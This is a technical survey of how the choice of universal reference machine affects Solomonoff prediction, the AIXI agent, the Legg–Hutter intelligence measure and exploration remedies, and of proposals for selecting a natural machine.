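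If the switch came after a million 0s instead of 20, $B$ would be just as confident and just as wrong, because $M$'s probability for a run of 0s levels off instead of falling towards zero. A designer can also make $B$ more confident. Giving the special sequence a weight of 1023/1024 raises the probability of the false prediction to 0.99997 and the total regret relative to $M$ to ten bits. But the designer cannot make such errors frequent. On an endless run of 0s, $B$'s total loss is six bits, and every forecast that favours a 1 adds more than one bit, so there can be at most five such forecasts.

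Hutter acknowledges that bounds on total error suit a long series of predictions but, after a fixed number of observations, give no guarantee about the next one. The main bound he could derive for a single step is weak. After $n$ identical bits, $M$ gives the opposite bit a probability of $2^{-K(n)}$, up to a constant factor. For most $n$ this is no more than about $1/n$, but it jumps at numbers with short descriptions. A learner who has seen the sun rise every day therefore assigns a higher probability to it failing to rise on day $2^{20}$ than on a day with a random number of similar size. These peaks are small under the ordinary prior, but the constant factor depends on the machine, and the machine behind $B$ makes the opposite bit nearly certain at $n = 20$.

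### What convergence means

A sum of squared errors can be finite only if the errors shrink towards zero. So for every computable distribution $\mu$, if the data come from $\mu$, then with probability one

$$M(b \mid x_{<n}) - \mu(b \mid x_{<n}) \to 0 \qquad (b = 0, 1).$$

The result holds for the prior of every universal machine. Since $M_U$ and $M_V$ both approach $\mu$, they also approach each other.

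A 1962 theorem by David Blackwell and Lester Dubins gives a stronger kind of agreement, called merging of opinions, in which predictions converge for the entire future and not just for the next bit. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016), $M$ merges with every computable distribution, even on a terrible reference machine. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the theorem to mixtures of semimeasures. Many Bayesians treat such results as an answer to the charge that priors are subjective, because people who start with different priors end up agreeing.

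Because this result holds only with probability one, it allows exceptions, provided that $\mu$ gives the whole set of them a probability of zero. If $\mu$ puts all its probability on one computable sequence, such as the binary digits of $\pi$, that sequence cannot be an exception, so every universal prior learns it. If $\mu$ is a fair coin, every individual sequence has a probability of zero, and the theorem does not determine which ones are exceptions.

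Hutter and Muchnik proved that, for at least one universal prior, the exceptions to convergence include a Martin-Löf random sequence. Martin-Löf randomness is the standard way to exclude atypical sequences, such as an endless run of heads. A sequence is Martin-Löf random relative to $\mu$ if it passes every statistical test that a program can carry out. Equivalently, $M$ assigns each of its initial segments at most some fixed multiple of that segment's probability under $\mu$.

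Their counterexample is again a mixture. They first use $M$ to define a particular random sequence $\alpha$ of fair coin tosses, bit by bit. The $n$th bit is 0 if $M$ assigns probability at most $2^{-n}$ to the earlier bits followed by a 0, and 1 otherwise. They then define a semimeasure $\nu$ that behaves like a fair coin on sequences that come before $\alpha$ in dictionary order and gives no probability to those that come after it. No program can compute $\alpha$, but one can approach it from below in this order, which is enough to approximate $\nu$ from below as well. Wherever $\alpha$ has a 0, a sequence with a 1 in that place would come after $\alpha$, so $\nu$ predicts the 0 with certainty. If the next bit of $\alpha$ is a 1, $\nu$ also assigns enough probability to the sequence so far to largely determine the predictions of a mixture in which it has a large weight.

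Hutter and Muchnik give $\nu$ a weight of 8/9 and $M$ a weight of 1/9. The resulting universal prior predicts these 0s with a probability of at least 2/3, although the true probability is one half. A 0 followed by a 1 keeps occurring at a steady rate in a random sequence, so the forecasts never converge to the true probability. The regret bound still holds. Because $\alpha$ is random, no universal prior can gain more than a constant number of bits on the fair coin, so this prior must lose on other bits whatever it gains on the favoured 0s.

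Hutter and Muchnik did not know whether every universal prior fails on some random sequence. They constructed a predictor that converges on every random sequence by including only hypotheses that are either proper distributions or give zero probability to all sufficiently long strings. This predictor is not universal, because it fails to dominate some of the other semimeasures. The link between randomness and agreement is closer for computable predictors. *Algorithmic randomness and the weak merging of computable probability measures* (2025) proves that a sequence passes a suitable family of tests for a distribution exactly when all computable distributions that start out sufficiently close to that distribution come to agree with it on the sequence.

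Sterkenburg proved a more general failure in 2018. For each pair of Solomonoff predictors, there are sequences on which their forecasts do not converge to one another. The convergence theorem implies that no such sequence is computable, and that under any computable source these sequences have a total probability of zero. How much they matter depends on whether one assumes that the data have a computable source. Even on these sequences, the total losses of the two predictors never differ by more than a compiler constant, so the difference in average loss per bit shrinks to zero.

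### Short data and long data

With short data, universality alone guarantees nothing about the next prediction. For any finite string and any continuation of it, one can build a universal machine whose prior predicts that continuation with probability as close to one as desired, in the same way as for the twenty 0s. Rathmanner and Hutter accept this, and add that the dependence on the machine fades as the data grow. They suggest placing background knowledge in front of the data to help it fade.

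A condition on the machine does give a guarantee for single predictions. Combining the two regret bounds for $U$ and $V$ gives

$$M_V(1 \mid x) \le 2^{\,c_{UV} + c_{VU}}\, M_U(1 \mid x)$$

for every string $x$, however short, and the same holds with the machines exchanged. If each machine can imitate the other with a prefix of three bits, an event with a probability of 0.001 on one has a probability of at most 0.064 on the other. But if the prefixes are 200 bits long, roughly the length of the self-interpreter for binary lambda calculus, the factor is $2^{400}$ and the inequality is useless.

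For long data, Solomonoff's bound guarantees that most predictions are good, but it doesn't identify the bad ones. Suppose again that the source has a complexity of 100 bits on $U$, and that moving to $V$ adds 200. The bound on $V$ then allows about 10,400 predictions that miss by 0.1 or more. It therefore doesn't restrict the first 10,000 predictions, but 10,400 is only about one per cent of a million.

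The amount of data a learner needs also depends on how informative the data are. Hutter gives the example of a source that repeatedly shows the same picture, which takes a million bits to describe. The bound on total error allows almost a million mistakes. A second bound, on the errors still to come after $n$ observations, replaces the complexity of the source with its complexity given the data so far, plus $K(n)$. Once the learner has seen the picture, describing the source takes only an instruction to repeat it, so the number of further mistakes is at most a constant, which still depends on the machine.

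These results concern the ideal learner. Neth argues in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that no computable approximation of it converges in the same way. The guarantees also require that the next observation arrives whatever the learner predicted, so that a confident error adds a few bits of loss and later observations correct it. They do not extend to an agent whose actions determine what it observes.

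## What the machine changes for an agent that acts

An agent learns only about the consequences of the actions it takes. Suppose an agent plays a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers that pay different rewards. If it always pulls the left lever, it gets no data about the right one. Two environments that differ only in what the right lever pays give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so its weights for them stay in the ratio the prior gave them, however long it plays.

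The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ after a history $h$ is the expected discounted reward from then on,

$$V^\pi_\nu(h) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}^\pi_\nu\big[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots \mid h\,\big],$$

where the factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total between 0 and 1. An arm that pays 0.2 on every pull therefore has a value of 0.2. AIXI doesn't know $\nu$ and uses the mixture $\xi$ of all environments in its place. As AIXI follows its own policy, its estimate of that policy's value converges to the true value, much as predictions converge. But Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, stress that this result does not cover the actions AIXI never takes. They conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem, and they support this with two constructions.

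### The indifference prior

In the first construction, the agent has a finite lifetime and cares only about its first $m$ rewards. Suppose there are two actions, written 0 and 1. Leike and Hutter take an ordinary reference machine $U$ and define a machine $U'$ that reads $m$ extra bits $s_1, \ldots, s_m$ in front of each program $p$. Whenever $s_k$ is 1, $U'$ flips the agent's $k$th action before passing it on:

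$$U'(s_{1:m}\,p,\ a_{1:t}) = U(p,\ a_{1:t}\ \text{xor}\ s_{1:t}).$$

On random input, the extra bits are coin tosses, so the program is equally likely to receive a 0 or a 1 whatever the agent does. Experience does not help, because even if the agent learns something about the first five tosses by pulling the left arm five times, the sixth is independent of them. Both actions therefore have the same estimated value in every cycle up to $m$, so every policy is optimal and AIXI's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties.

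$U'$ is universal because a prefix of $m$ zeros makes it behave like $U$. Leike and Hutter still consider it unnatural because it has no programs of $m$ bits or fewer. They compare this to prediction, where a machine without short programs gives no useful limit on the number of early mistakes. The indifference ends if the designer extends the agent's lifetime beyond $m$ without changing the machine.

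### The dogmatic prior

Their second construction does not need a finite lifetime. Choose any computable policy $\pi$. Let $\nu$ be an environment that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and pays nothing forever once the agent departs from it. The new prior combines the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

Because $\xi'$ contains $\xi$, it gives positive weight to every environment and is a universal mixture. Leike and Hutter call it the dogmatic prior. They prove that if the agent has followed $\pi$ so far, and the value of continuing with $\pi$ under $\xi$ is above $\varepsilon$, then $\pi$'s next action is the only optimal one.

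For the bandit, let $\pi$ be the policy of always pulling the left arm, and let $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The weights of $\nu$ and $\xi$ are then 0.5 and 0.05. After a history $h$ of left pulls, the share of $\nu$ is

$$\frac{0.5\,\nu(h)}{0.5\,\nu(h) + 0.05\,\xi(h)} = \frac{0.5}{0.55} = \frac{10}{11},$$

because $\nu$ copies $\xi$ along this path, and so $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$. Each observation multiplies both weights by the same number. The shares are 10/11 and 1/11 at the start, and they are still 10/11 and 1/11 after a million pulls.

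Suppose the left arm always gives a reward of 0.2 and the right arm always gives a reward of 1. After enough pulls of the left arm, $\xi$ predicts a reward of 0.2 for it.

| Next pull | Value in $\nu$ (share 10/11) | Value in $\xi$ (share 1/11) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, and left from then on | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| right | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.1/1.1, about 0.09 |

Even if $\xi$ were certain that the right arm paid the maximum, the agent would estimate its value at only 0.09. It therefore never pulls that arm, and earns 0.2 per pull instead of 1. A single pull would correct the error, because a reward of 1 is impossible in $\nu$ after a departure. The earlier learner, which expected a 1 after twenty 0s, saw the twenty-first 0 regardless of its prediction, and that refuted its false hypothesis. Here the agent can refute $\nu$ only by pulling the right arm, which it avoids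 because of $\nu$.

The argument requires the left arm's expected reward under $\xi$ to be high enough at every stage, including the first few pulls. If the arm gave a reward of only 0.05, the agent would leave it once the right arm's value under $\xi$ exceeded 0.55, since $0.55/11 = 0.05$. As Leike and Hutter put it, an agent with such poor prospects has little to lose. A designer can prevent the switch by choosing a smaller $\varepsilon$.

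As long as the agent pulls the left arm, it makes the same predictions as an agent with the ordinary prior $\xi$, and these predictions become accurate.

The same construction can keep AIXI in any loop of actions that yields a small reward. It can also make AIXI worse than chance at a prediction task that gives a reward of 1 for each correct bit. If the policy $\pi$ gets only every third bit right, AIXI follows it and receives an average reward of 1/3, while random guessing would receive 1/2. Leike and Hutter note an exception for an agent that cares only about the next reward. Once such an agent has learned that $\pi$ is about to guess wrong, it expects no reward from following $\pi$, so the penalty for departing from $\pi$ does not deter it.

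Leike gives a slightly different version in his thesis, with weights $\varepsilon$ and $1-\varepsilon$, which makes the limit for the right arm 0.1 instead of 0.09. He pairs each environment with its own punishing copy, so the argument also applies to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture $\xi$.

### A small constant with a large effect

The dogmatic machine is close to the ordinary machine $U$ in terms of compiler constants. Leike and Hutter show that it can imitate $U$ with a prefix of $-\log_2 \varepsilon$ bits, rounded up, which is 4 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. To imitate the dogmatic machine, $U$ needs descriptions of itself, the policy $\pi$ and $\varepsilon$, plus a constant. A policy as simple as always pulling the left arm adds very little to that length. The machine with 1,000 coin tosses built in was much further from $U$.

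With a 4-bit prefix, a predictor's extra loss is at most 4 bits over its whole future, but the agent at the bandit can still lose four-fifths of the available reward on every pull.

A computable version of AIXI can depend on the machine even when no program changes length. Hutter's AIXItl runs only policies that come with a proof that they never overestimate their own value. Leike considers proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. He modifies $U$ so that it also searches for a contradiction in these axioms, a little further in each cycle, and reports an impossibly high value on finding one. If the axioms are consistent, the search never succeeds, and the modified machine gives the same output as $U$ on every program. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot rule out overestimation for any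 policy. AIXItl then has no policy to run, however much time and memory it has.

### Legg–Hutter intelligence

Shane Legg and Hutter proposed a measure of intelligence based on the same mixture in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They wanted to capture how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy is its value in each environment before any data, weighted by the environment's simplicity:

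$$\Upsilon_\xi(\pi) = \sum_\nu w_\nu V^\pi_\nu = V^\pi_\xi, \qquad w_\nu = 2^{-K(\nu)}.$$

AIXI gets the highest possible score when it uses the same machine as the measure, because it is defined as the policy with the highest value in $\xi$. *From AGI to ASI* presents this optimality as the basis of the measure.

If AIXI and the measure that scores it use different machines, AIXI can score close to the minimum. To show this, Leike and Hutter first find a computable policy that scores almost as badly as possible. A lookup table of the worst policy's first $k$ actions is enough, since discounting makes later rewards negligible for large $k$. They then build a dogmatic prior for this policy. The value that $\xi$ gives the policy is positive after every history of up to $k$ steps, and there are finitely many such histories, so $\varepsilon$ can be chosen below all these values. AIXI then imitates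 the bad policy for $k$ steps. It scores worse than an agent that acts at random, which scores one half if the prior treats high and low rewards symmetrically.

One can also change the measure and leave AIXI as it is. AIXI on a given machine takes some first action $a$. An environment could give a reward of 0 forever after $a$ and a reward of 1 forever after any other first action. If the measure gives this environment a weight of 0.999, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any deterministic policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

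By the same method, any computable policy can score close to the maximum. Under a dogmatic prior for doing nothing, AIXI does nothing for as long as the rewards matter, so a policy of doing nothing scores almost as highly as AIXI. Leike and Hutter conclude that, without a reason to prefer one reference machine over others, the measure is entirely subjective.

### Pareto optimality

A criterion that does not use the weights, such as Pareto optimality, would avoid this problem. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal for every universal prior. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so the result does not distinguish AIXI from any other policy.

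Suppose that some policy $\tilde\pi$ did at least as well as $\pi$ everywhere and better somewhere. The two must then choose different actions after some history $h'$ that both can reach. Take an environment that produces the observations and rewards in $h'$ as long as the agent plays the actions in $h'$. If the agent's next action is the one $\pi$ would take, the environment gives a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it gives 0. In this environment $\pi$ does better than $\tilde\pi$, which contradicts the assumption.

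The environment is computable even if $\pi$ isn't, because a program for it only has to store one finite history and one action. Leike and Hutter call it a "buddy environment", and for each rival, every policy has one in which it does better than that rival. Leike extends the proof to policies that choose actions at random.

Every policy is Pareto optimal, whichever reference machine is used. Requiring a maximal Legg–Hutter score excludes many policies, but which ones it excludes depends on the machine. The dogmatic agent at the bandit is also optimal if the standard is expected reward under its own prior.

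### A practical intelligence test

These results concern machines built to cause trouble. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) asked how the measure behaves on a simple machine that was not designed to do so. Bill Hibbard had pointed out in 2009 that the measure depends on the machine. Legg and Veness accepted that some machines would cause serious problems, but they expected a fairly natural one to give sensible results.

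Legg and Veness chose BF, a programming language by Urban Müller with eight instructions, such as moving a pointer along a tape or adding one to the current cell. Their test generates random BF programs and uses them as environments. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's recent actions and writes a reward between −100 and 100, followed by an observation. They added an instruction that writes a random symbol, and they stopped any program that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of the rewards, so that an agent acting at random scores zero. An agent's score, its Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, is its average reward over the sampled programs. Short programs are sampled more often, so the test doesn't need to compute $K$ to weight the environments.

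Legg and Veness tested a random agent; Freq, which tracks the average reward of each action and ignores observations; three versions of Q-learning, a standard learning algorithm; and MC-AIXI, an approximation of AIXI. They ran 10,000 samples per test for all agents except MC-AIXI, which was much slower. In episodes of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked as expected, with the random agent lowest, followed by Freq, the Q-learning agents in order of sophistication, and MC-AIXI. In shorter episodes MC-AIXI no longer ranked first, apparently because its complex model takes longer to learn. More planning consistently raised its score. A longer memory for recent events stopped helping at a depth of about eight, though the error bars were too wide to be sure.

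To test sensitivity to the machine, Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, swapped the order of reward and observation, lengthened the observations and raised the limit on computing time. None of this changed the results qualitatively, but every variant was based on the same language, BF. They acknowledge that they tried no other reference machine, though they are somewhat encouraged that BF was the first one they tried. They expect a machine resembling Lisp to favour agents that are good with lists, and one resembling Prolog to favour those good with logical rules. The experiment shows that at least one simple language gives a sensible ranking of a few familiar algorithms, but it does not show how much a second language would change the ranking.

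Legg and Veness also suggest that a very powerful agent such as AIXI would score well on any machine if it could practise on sampled environments before the test. Under the dogmatic prior, however, practice would help the agent at the bandit only if it led the agent to depart from its policy, for example because the policy earned almost nothing in one of the sampled environments.

### Why AIXI stops exploring on every machine

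Leike and Hutter agree that their bad machines are unnatural, and they discuss criteria that might exclude such machines. But AIXI would still explore too little with the machines that remained. Laurent Orseau proved that, for every universal prior, there is a computable environment in which AIXI never becomes optimal.

Leike's version of the proof uses an environment in which one action, $\beta$, always gives a reward of 1/2. The other, $\alpha$, starts a detour without rewards. A detour that begins at time $t$ is so long that rewards after it are worth at most $1/t$ in total. Suppose AIXI took the detour infinitely often. At the start of each late detour, the true value of its policy would be close to zero, and its estimate would have to converge to that value. But the environment is deterministic, so correct observations never reduce the environment's weight $w$ in the mixture. Since always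 choosing $\beta$ has value 1/2 there, AIXI's estimate of the best available value can never fall below $w/2$. This contradiction means AIXI must eventually stop taking the detour.

Now consider an environment that is identical up to that point, but in which $\alpha$ then starts to yield rewards of 1. AIXI never finds out, and from then on the value of its policy is 1/2 below the optimum. Orseau calls this the good enough effect, because the agent decides that its current strategy is good enough and that further exploration isn't worth the expected loss of reward. The choice of machine affects when exploration stops, but for every universal machine there is some environment in which it stops too early.

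AIXI can do better in narrower classes of environments. In an ergodic Markov decision process, the next state depends only on the current state and action, and the agent can always get back to any state it has left. AIXI becomes optimal in such environments if they have finitely many states and its effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining rewards no longer matter much, grows without limit. The agent can then explore everything again, because doing so takes a vanishing share of the horizon. With a constant discount factor, the horizon does not grow. For $\gamma = 0.9$, rewards from the 23rd step onwards, counted from any point in the agent's life, make up less than a tenth of the maximum value. Leike notes that a dogmatic prior can then trap AIXI even in these environments.

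### Exploration as a remedy

The agent fails here because it lacks data, not because it can't learn from it. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy can become optimal by learning from the history that some other policy generates, AIXI can too. An AIXI agent that watched someone else pull both arms would soon learn to prefer the better one. One remedy is therefore to make the agent explore more than it would under its prior alone.

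Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds periods of exploration to AIXI, each lasting a whole effective horizon, because a shorter period might end before a delayed reward arrives. With any reference machine, BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal, which means that the gap between its value and the best possible value, averaged over time, shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. The proof requires the effective horizon to grow, but more slowly than time.

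A Thompson sampling agent instead draws one environment at random according to its current weights, follows the best policy for that environment for an effective horizon, and then draws again. Leike proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value shrinks to zero in every environment of the class, without any condition on how the horizon grows.

In the bandit problem, Thompson sampling eventually overcomes the dogmatic prior. Suppose the true environment has a weight of 1/1,024 in $\xi$, and so a share of 1/11,264 in $\xi'$. This share cannot fall while the agent pulls the left arm, because the true environment predicts every reward correctly. The agent should therefore need at most 11,264 draws on average before it pulls the right arm, or about 248,000 pulls if each draw lasts for 22 pulls. Without the dogmatic prior, the same calculation gives about 22,500 pulls.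 The machine no longer determines whether the agent finds the better arm, but it still affects how long the search may take.

Exploration can also waste reward. Leike describes a bandit in which arm 1 gives a reward slightly below 1, one of $n$ other arms gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. A Bayesian agent with a constant discount factor keeps pulling arm 1 if its reward is close enough to 1. Thompson sampling tries about $n/2$ arms on average before it finds the best one. With 1,000 arms and a reward of 0.999 for arm 1, the Bayesian agent forfeits about 1 unit of reward over the first 1,000 pulls, compared with about 500 for Thompson sampling.

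More seriously, some environments contain traps. If the environment were the $\nu$ of the dogmatic prior, the agent would lose every later reward by pulling the right arm once. An agent that has pulled only the left arm cannot distinguish this environment from one in which the right arm gives a reward of 1, so any agent that is certain to find the better arm in the second will ruin itself in the first. Leike and Hutter warn that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. They add that an agent can satisfy weak asymptotic optimality by walking into a trap, because the definition compares it only with the best policy from its current position. Leike shows that if an agent can always recover from its mistakes, and discounting meets some conditions, asymptotic optimality limits the total loss enough that the average reward lost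 per step shrinks to zero.

### Recent guarantees

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* still calls AIXI "nearly parameter-free", but adds that objective guarantees are difficult to prove for agents meant to succeed in a vast range of environments. In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) prove such a guarantee for a new agent called AIQI. AIQI applies universal induction directly to the total reward that follows each action, without modeling its environment as AIXI does, and chooses the action with the highest predicted total. With a small fixed probability $\tau$, it picks an action at random instead.

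In every environment of the class, the gap between AIQI's value and the best possible value eventually stays below any tolerance the designer has set. Kim and Lee contrast this with an earlier theorem by Lattimore and Hutter, which shows that no deterministic policy, including AIXI on any machine, can guarantee a tolerance below 1/4. Kim and Lee also prove a result similar to AIQI's for Self-AIXI, an agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, after adding random exploration to it.

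The guarantee requires what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning that the agent's hypotheses must include the true probabilities of its own future rewards. This is demanding because those rewards depend on how the agent itself will act. Kim and Lee satisfy the condition with a known construction called a reflective oracle. AIQI also lacks AIXI's ability to learn the best policy from data that another policy generated. From such data, AIQI may learn which actions are best for an agent that keeps following that other policy.

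Kim and Lee's theorem gives a sufficient rate of exploration, $\tau \le \text{tolerance} \times (1-\gamma)/10$. For a tolerance of 0.1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, at most one action in 1,000 is random. At that rate, an agent at the two-armed bandit tries the right arm by chance about once in 2,000 pulls, whatever its prior. But if a reward required three particular actions in a row, all of which the agent thought inferior, it would take them by chance from only about one starting point in eight billion. If the right arm were a trap, the agent would have less than a one per cent chance of avoiding it for 10,000 pulls. Once trapped, it would earn nothing but still satisfy the guarantee, because no policy could earn anything from there.

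## Attempts to find a natural machine

Leike and Hutter call the machines behind the indifference and dogmatic priors unnatural, but there is no generally accepted definition of a natural machine. In *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), Hutter calls identifying natural universal machines the most important open problem he lists, and probably the hardest. He suggests the more modest goal of listing good properties and showing that some machines have all of them.

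### Short compilers to a standard machine

In 2005, Hutter suggested fixing a standard machine $U$ and admitting another machine only if $U$ can imitate it with a short prefix. Leike and Hutter consider adding the reverse requirement, that the other machine can also imitate $U$ with a short prefix. The aim is to limit how much bias a designer can introduce by giving very short programs to complicated and unusual environments.

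Three machines from the previous sections show what the two requirements exclude.

| Machine | Prefix with which $U$ imitates it | Prefix with which it imitates $U$ |
|---|---|---|
| $V$, with 1,000 coin tosses built in | at least 989 bits | 1 bit |
| indifference machine for a lifetime of $m$ cycles | the number $m$ and a fixed routine | $m$ bits |
| dogmatic machine for a simple policy, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | the policy and a fixed routine | 4 bits |

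Hutter's original requirement excludes $V$ but admits the indifference machine, which the reverse requirement excludes if $m$ is large. The dogmatic machine has short prefixes in both directions, so a limit strict enough to exclude it would probably exclude many harmless machines too. Even ordinary programming languages can need hundreds of bits to imitate one another.

The test also depends on the choice of $U$. If $V$ were the standard, $V$ would pass and $U$ would fail the reverse requirement. Prefixes can be chained, so machines within 100 bits of a standard in both directions are within 200 bits of one another. The test therefore picks out a group of similar machines around any standard, but the group around $U$ differs from the group around $V$. Leike and Hutter conclude that the requirement still leaves the standard machine to be chosen.

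### A random walk over machines

In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to identify natural machines without relying on an outside standard. He noticed that $V$ can imitate $U$ very easily, while $U$ can imitate $V$ only with great difficulty, and he conjectured that unnatural machines are generally hard to imitate. If so, how easily machines imitate one another could determine which of them are natural.

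His method is a random walk. After a machine reads a bit, it behaves on the remaining input like some machine, possibly a different one. If the original machine is universal, at least one of the two machines it can turn into, after a 0 or after a 1, is universal too. The walk starts at any universal machine. At each step, if both of the possible next machines are universal, it moves to each with probability 1/2, and if only one is, it moves there. From $V$ the walk goes straight to $U$, because after a 0 $V$ can only print its 1,000 coin tosses and so is not universal. Getting from $U$ back to $V$ would require at least 989 suitable bits to come up by chance.

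Müller hoped that the walk would have a stationary distribution, a set of weights $\mu$ on the machines that one more step leaves unchanged:

$$\mu(U) = \sum_{V} \mu(V)\,P(V \to U).$$

Suppose there were only two machines, $A$ and $B$, and the walk moved from $A$ to $B$ with probability 0.001 and from $B$ to $A$ with probability 0.5. In the long run, it moves equally often in each direction, so $0.001\,\mu(A) = 0.5\,\mu(B)$, where $\mu$ is the fraction of time spent at each machine. The walk therefore spends 99.8 per cent of its time at $A$, wherever it started. With such weights for all universal machines, one could define a string's probability as the weighted average of the probabilities the machines assign to it, without choosing a reference machine.

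Müller proved that no stationary distribution exists. His proof uses an endless series of machines $M_1, M_2, M_3, \ldots$ The machine $M_i$ reads $i$ bits. If they are all 0, it behaves like $U$ from then on, and otherwise it behaves like $M_{i+1}$. Every machine in the series is universal, because enough 0s turn it into $U$. But the walk moves from $M_i$ to $M_{i+1}$ with probability $1 - 2^{-i}$, so the probability that it stays in the series forever is

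$$\tfrac12 \times \tfrac34 \times \tfrac78 \times \tfrac{15}{16} \times \cdots \approx 0.289.$$

A walk that starts at $M_1$ therefore has at least a 29 per cent chance of never returning there. Since the walk can get from any universal machine to any other, this rules out a stationary distribution, and the probability of finding the walk at any particular machine falls to zero in the long run. Müller compares $M_1$ to a computer virus because each machine in the series mostly produces slightly modified copies of itself.

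Müller gives an example in which restricting the walk to a smaller set of machines removes the series. He chooses a short string as a reset word and allows only machines that go back to imitating a fixed universal machine $U$ whenever the word occurs in their input. If the reset word has two bits, the walk spends at least a quarter of its time at one particular machine, and a stationary distribution exists. Using this distribution removes some of the arbitrariness of using a single machine. For example, if every machine in the set has a twin in the set that prints the same output with 0s and 1s exchanged, then 10111 and 01000 have the same probability. But the distribution still depends on the reset word and on $U$.

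Müller's second proof explains why no restriction can remove the dependence entirely. Any computable rule that renames strings one for one can be applied to the outputs of every machine in a set, so that a machine that used to print 0000 now prints 1011, for example. The renaming does not change the moves between machines, so if the original set has a stationary distribution, the renamed set has one too, with the same probabilities attached to different strings. There is no reason to call either set more natural than the other. The set of all universal machines contains every renamed version of each of its members, so a stationary distribution on it would have to give every string the same probability as infinitely many others. That is impossible, because the probabilities would add up to more than one unless they were all zero.

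Like the uniform prior over functions in the first section, a weighting that treats all renamings alike gives 0000 no more weight than 1011, so it cannot favour simple strings.

Müller concludes that every attempt to eliminate the machine must fail because it will face the same ambiguity. This conclusion rests on what such attempts have in common and is not a theorem about all of them. A critic could reply that some renamings are more natural than others, since exchanging 0s and 1s takes a very short program, while swapping 0000 with one particular random string of 1,000 bits takes a long one. But measuring the length of those programs also requires choosing a machine.

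### Averaging over all machines

Instead of deriving the weights from the machines, one can simply choose some and average. Young does this in his hierarchical version of Solomonoff induction. He gives every universal machine $U_i$ a positive weight $H(U_i)$ and predicts with

$$P_H(x) = \sum_i H(U_i)\,M_{U_i}(x).$$

Young calls the weights a hyperprior, because each machine already supplies a prior over strings. His main theorem is that mixtures of universal mixtures are exactly the universal mixtures, provided that a program can approximate the weights from below, so averaging in this way produces no new priors.

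One direction of the proof is short. If an average gives a universal mixture weight $h$, and that mixture gives a semimeasure weight $w$, then the average gives the semimeasure weight at least $hw$. The average therefore includes every semimeasure that the mixture includes, so it is also a universal mixture.

For the other direction, start with any universal mixture $\xi$ and let $c$ be any average over all universal mixtures. A program can approximate $c$ from below, so $c$ is one of the semimeasures in $\xi$ and has some positive weight there. Choose a number $\delta$ smaller than that weight, remove $\delta c$ from $\xi$, and rescale what is left to obtain $\xi'$. Then

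$$\xi = (1-\delta)\,\xi' + \delta\,c.$$

All the weights in $\xi'$ are still positive, so $\xi'$ is a universal mixture. In the equation, $\xi$ is therefore an average that includes every universal mixture, most of them only through $c$. Since $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small, almost all the weight can be on $\xi'$ alone.

Any universal prior is therefore an average over all universal machines, including the prior $B$ that gave a high probability to a 1 after twenty 0s. Averaging excludes no universal prior unless one restricts the weights. Suppose the average gives a weight of $h$ to $V$, the machine with 1,000 coin tosses built in. $V$ prints those tosses with a probability of at least 1/2, so their averaged probability is at least $h/2$. For this to be as low as $2^{-1000}$, as one would expect of coin tosses, $h$ must be no more than $2^{-999}$. A hyperprior could make $h$ this small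 by giving less weight to machines with longer descriptions, but the lengths depend on the machine that reads the descriptions. Young himself says that his method depends on the hyperprior just as Solomonoff's depends on the machine.

The theorem does remove the need to list the universal machines separately. No program can list all of them and nothing else, because no general procedure decides whether a machine is universal. Young shows that a hyperprior over all machines, universal or not, leads to the same class of priors as one over universal machines alone.

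The hierarchy is also useful when the data consist of many separate sequences from one source, such as a collection of documents. Each sequence updates the weights over machines, and the next sequence starts from the updated weights. If the machine that generates the data has a weight of $2^{-200}$ in the hyperprior, the total regret is at most 200 bits, or an average of 0.2 bits per sequence over a thousand sequences. Young describes this as a Solomonoff predictor updating its own machine. Data can therefore partly correct a poor choice of machine, but someone still has to choose the initial weights.

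### The smallest machine

It seems reasonable to choose the smallest universal machine, which would rule out a machine with 1,000 unnecessary coin tosses built in, but the choice depends on how size is measured. For Turing machines, the usual measures are the number of states and the number of symbols. A machine with fewer states may have more symbols, so someone has to decide how much weight to give each. Both measures also presuppose the Turing machine's format, in which moving the head one cell is a basic instruction and writing 1,000 particular bits is not.

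Even in a fixed format, a small machine may require long programs. The machine $W$ accepts only programs written as long runs of 1s. It may well be easier to build than a machine that decodes programs efficiently, but the invariance theorem fails for it.

Other proposals measure the length of an interpreter. According to *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025), in 1977 Leonid Levin described a method for constructing concise reference machines, and Gregory Chaitin later based one on a version of Lisp. Tromp has also used combinatory logic, a language without variables that builds programs by applying a few basic functions to one another, and compressed its universal program to 425 bits. Choosing a specific machine allows the theory's unknown constants to be replaced with numbers. On Tromp's machine, for example,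 the complexity of a pair of strings is at most the complexity of the first, plus that of the second given a shortest program for the first, plus 1,876 bits.

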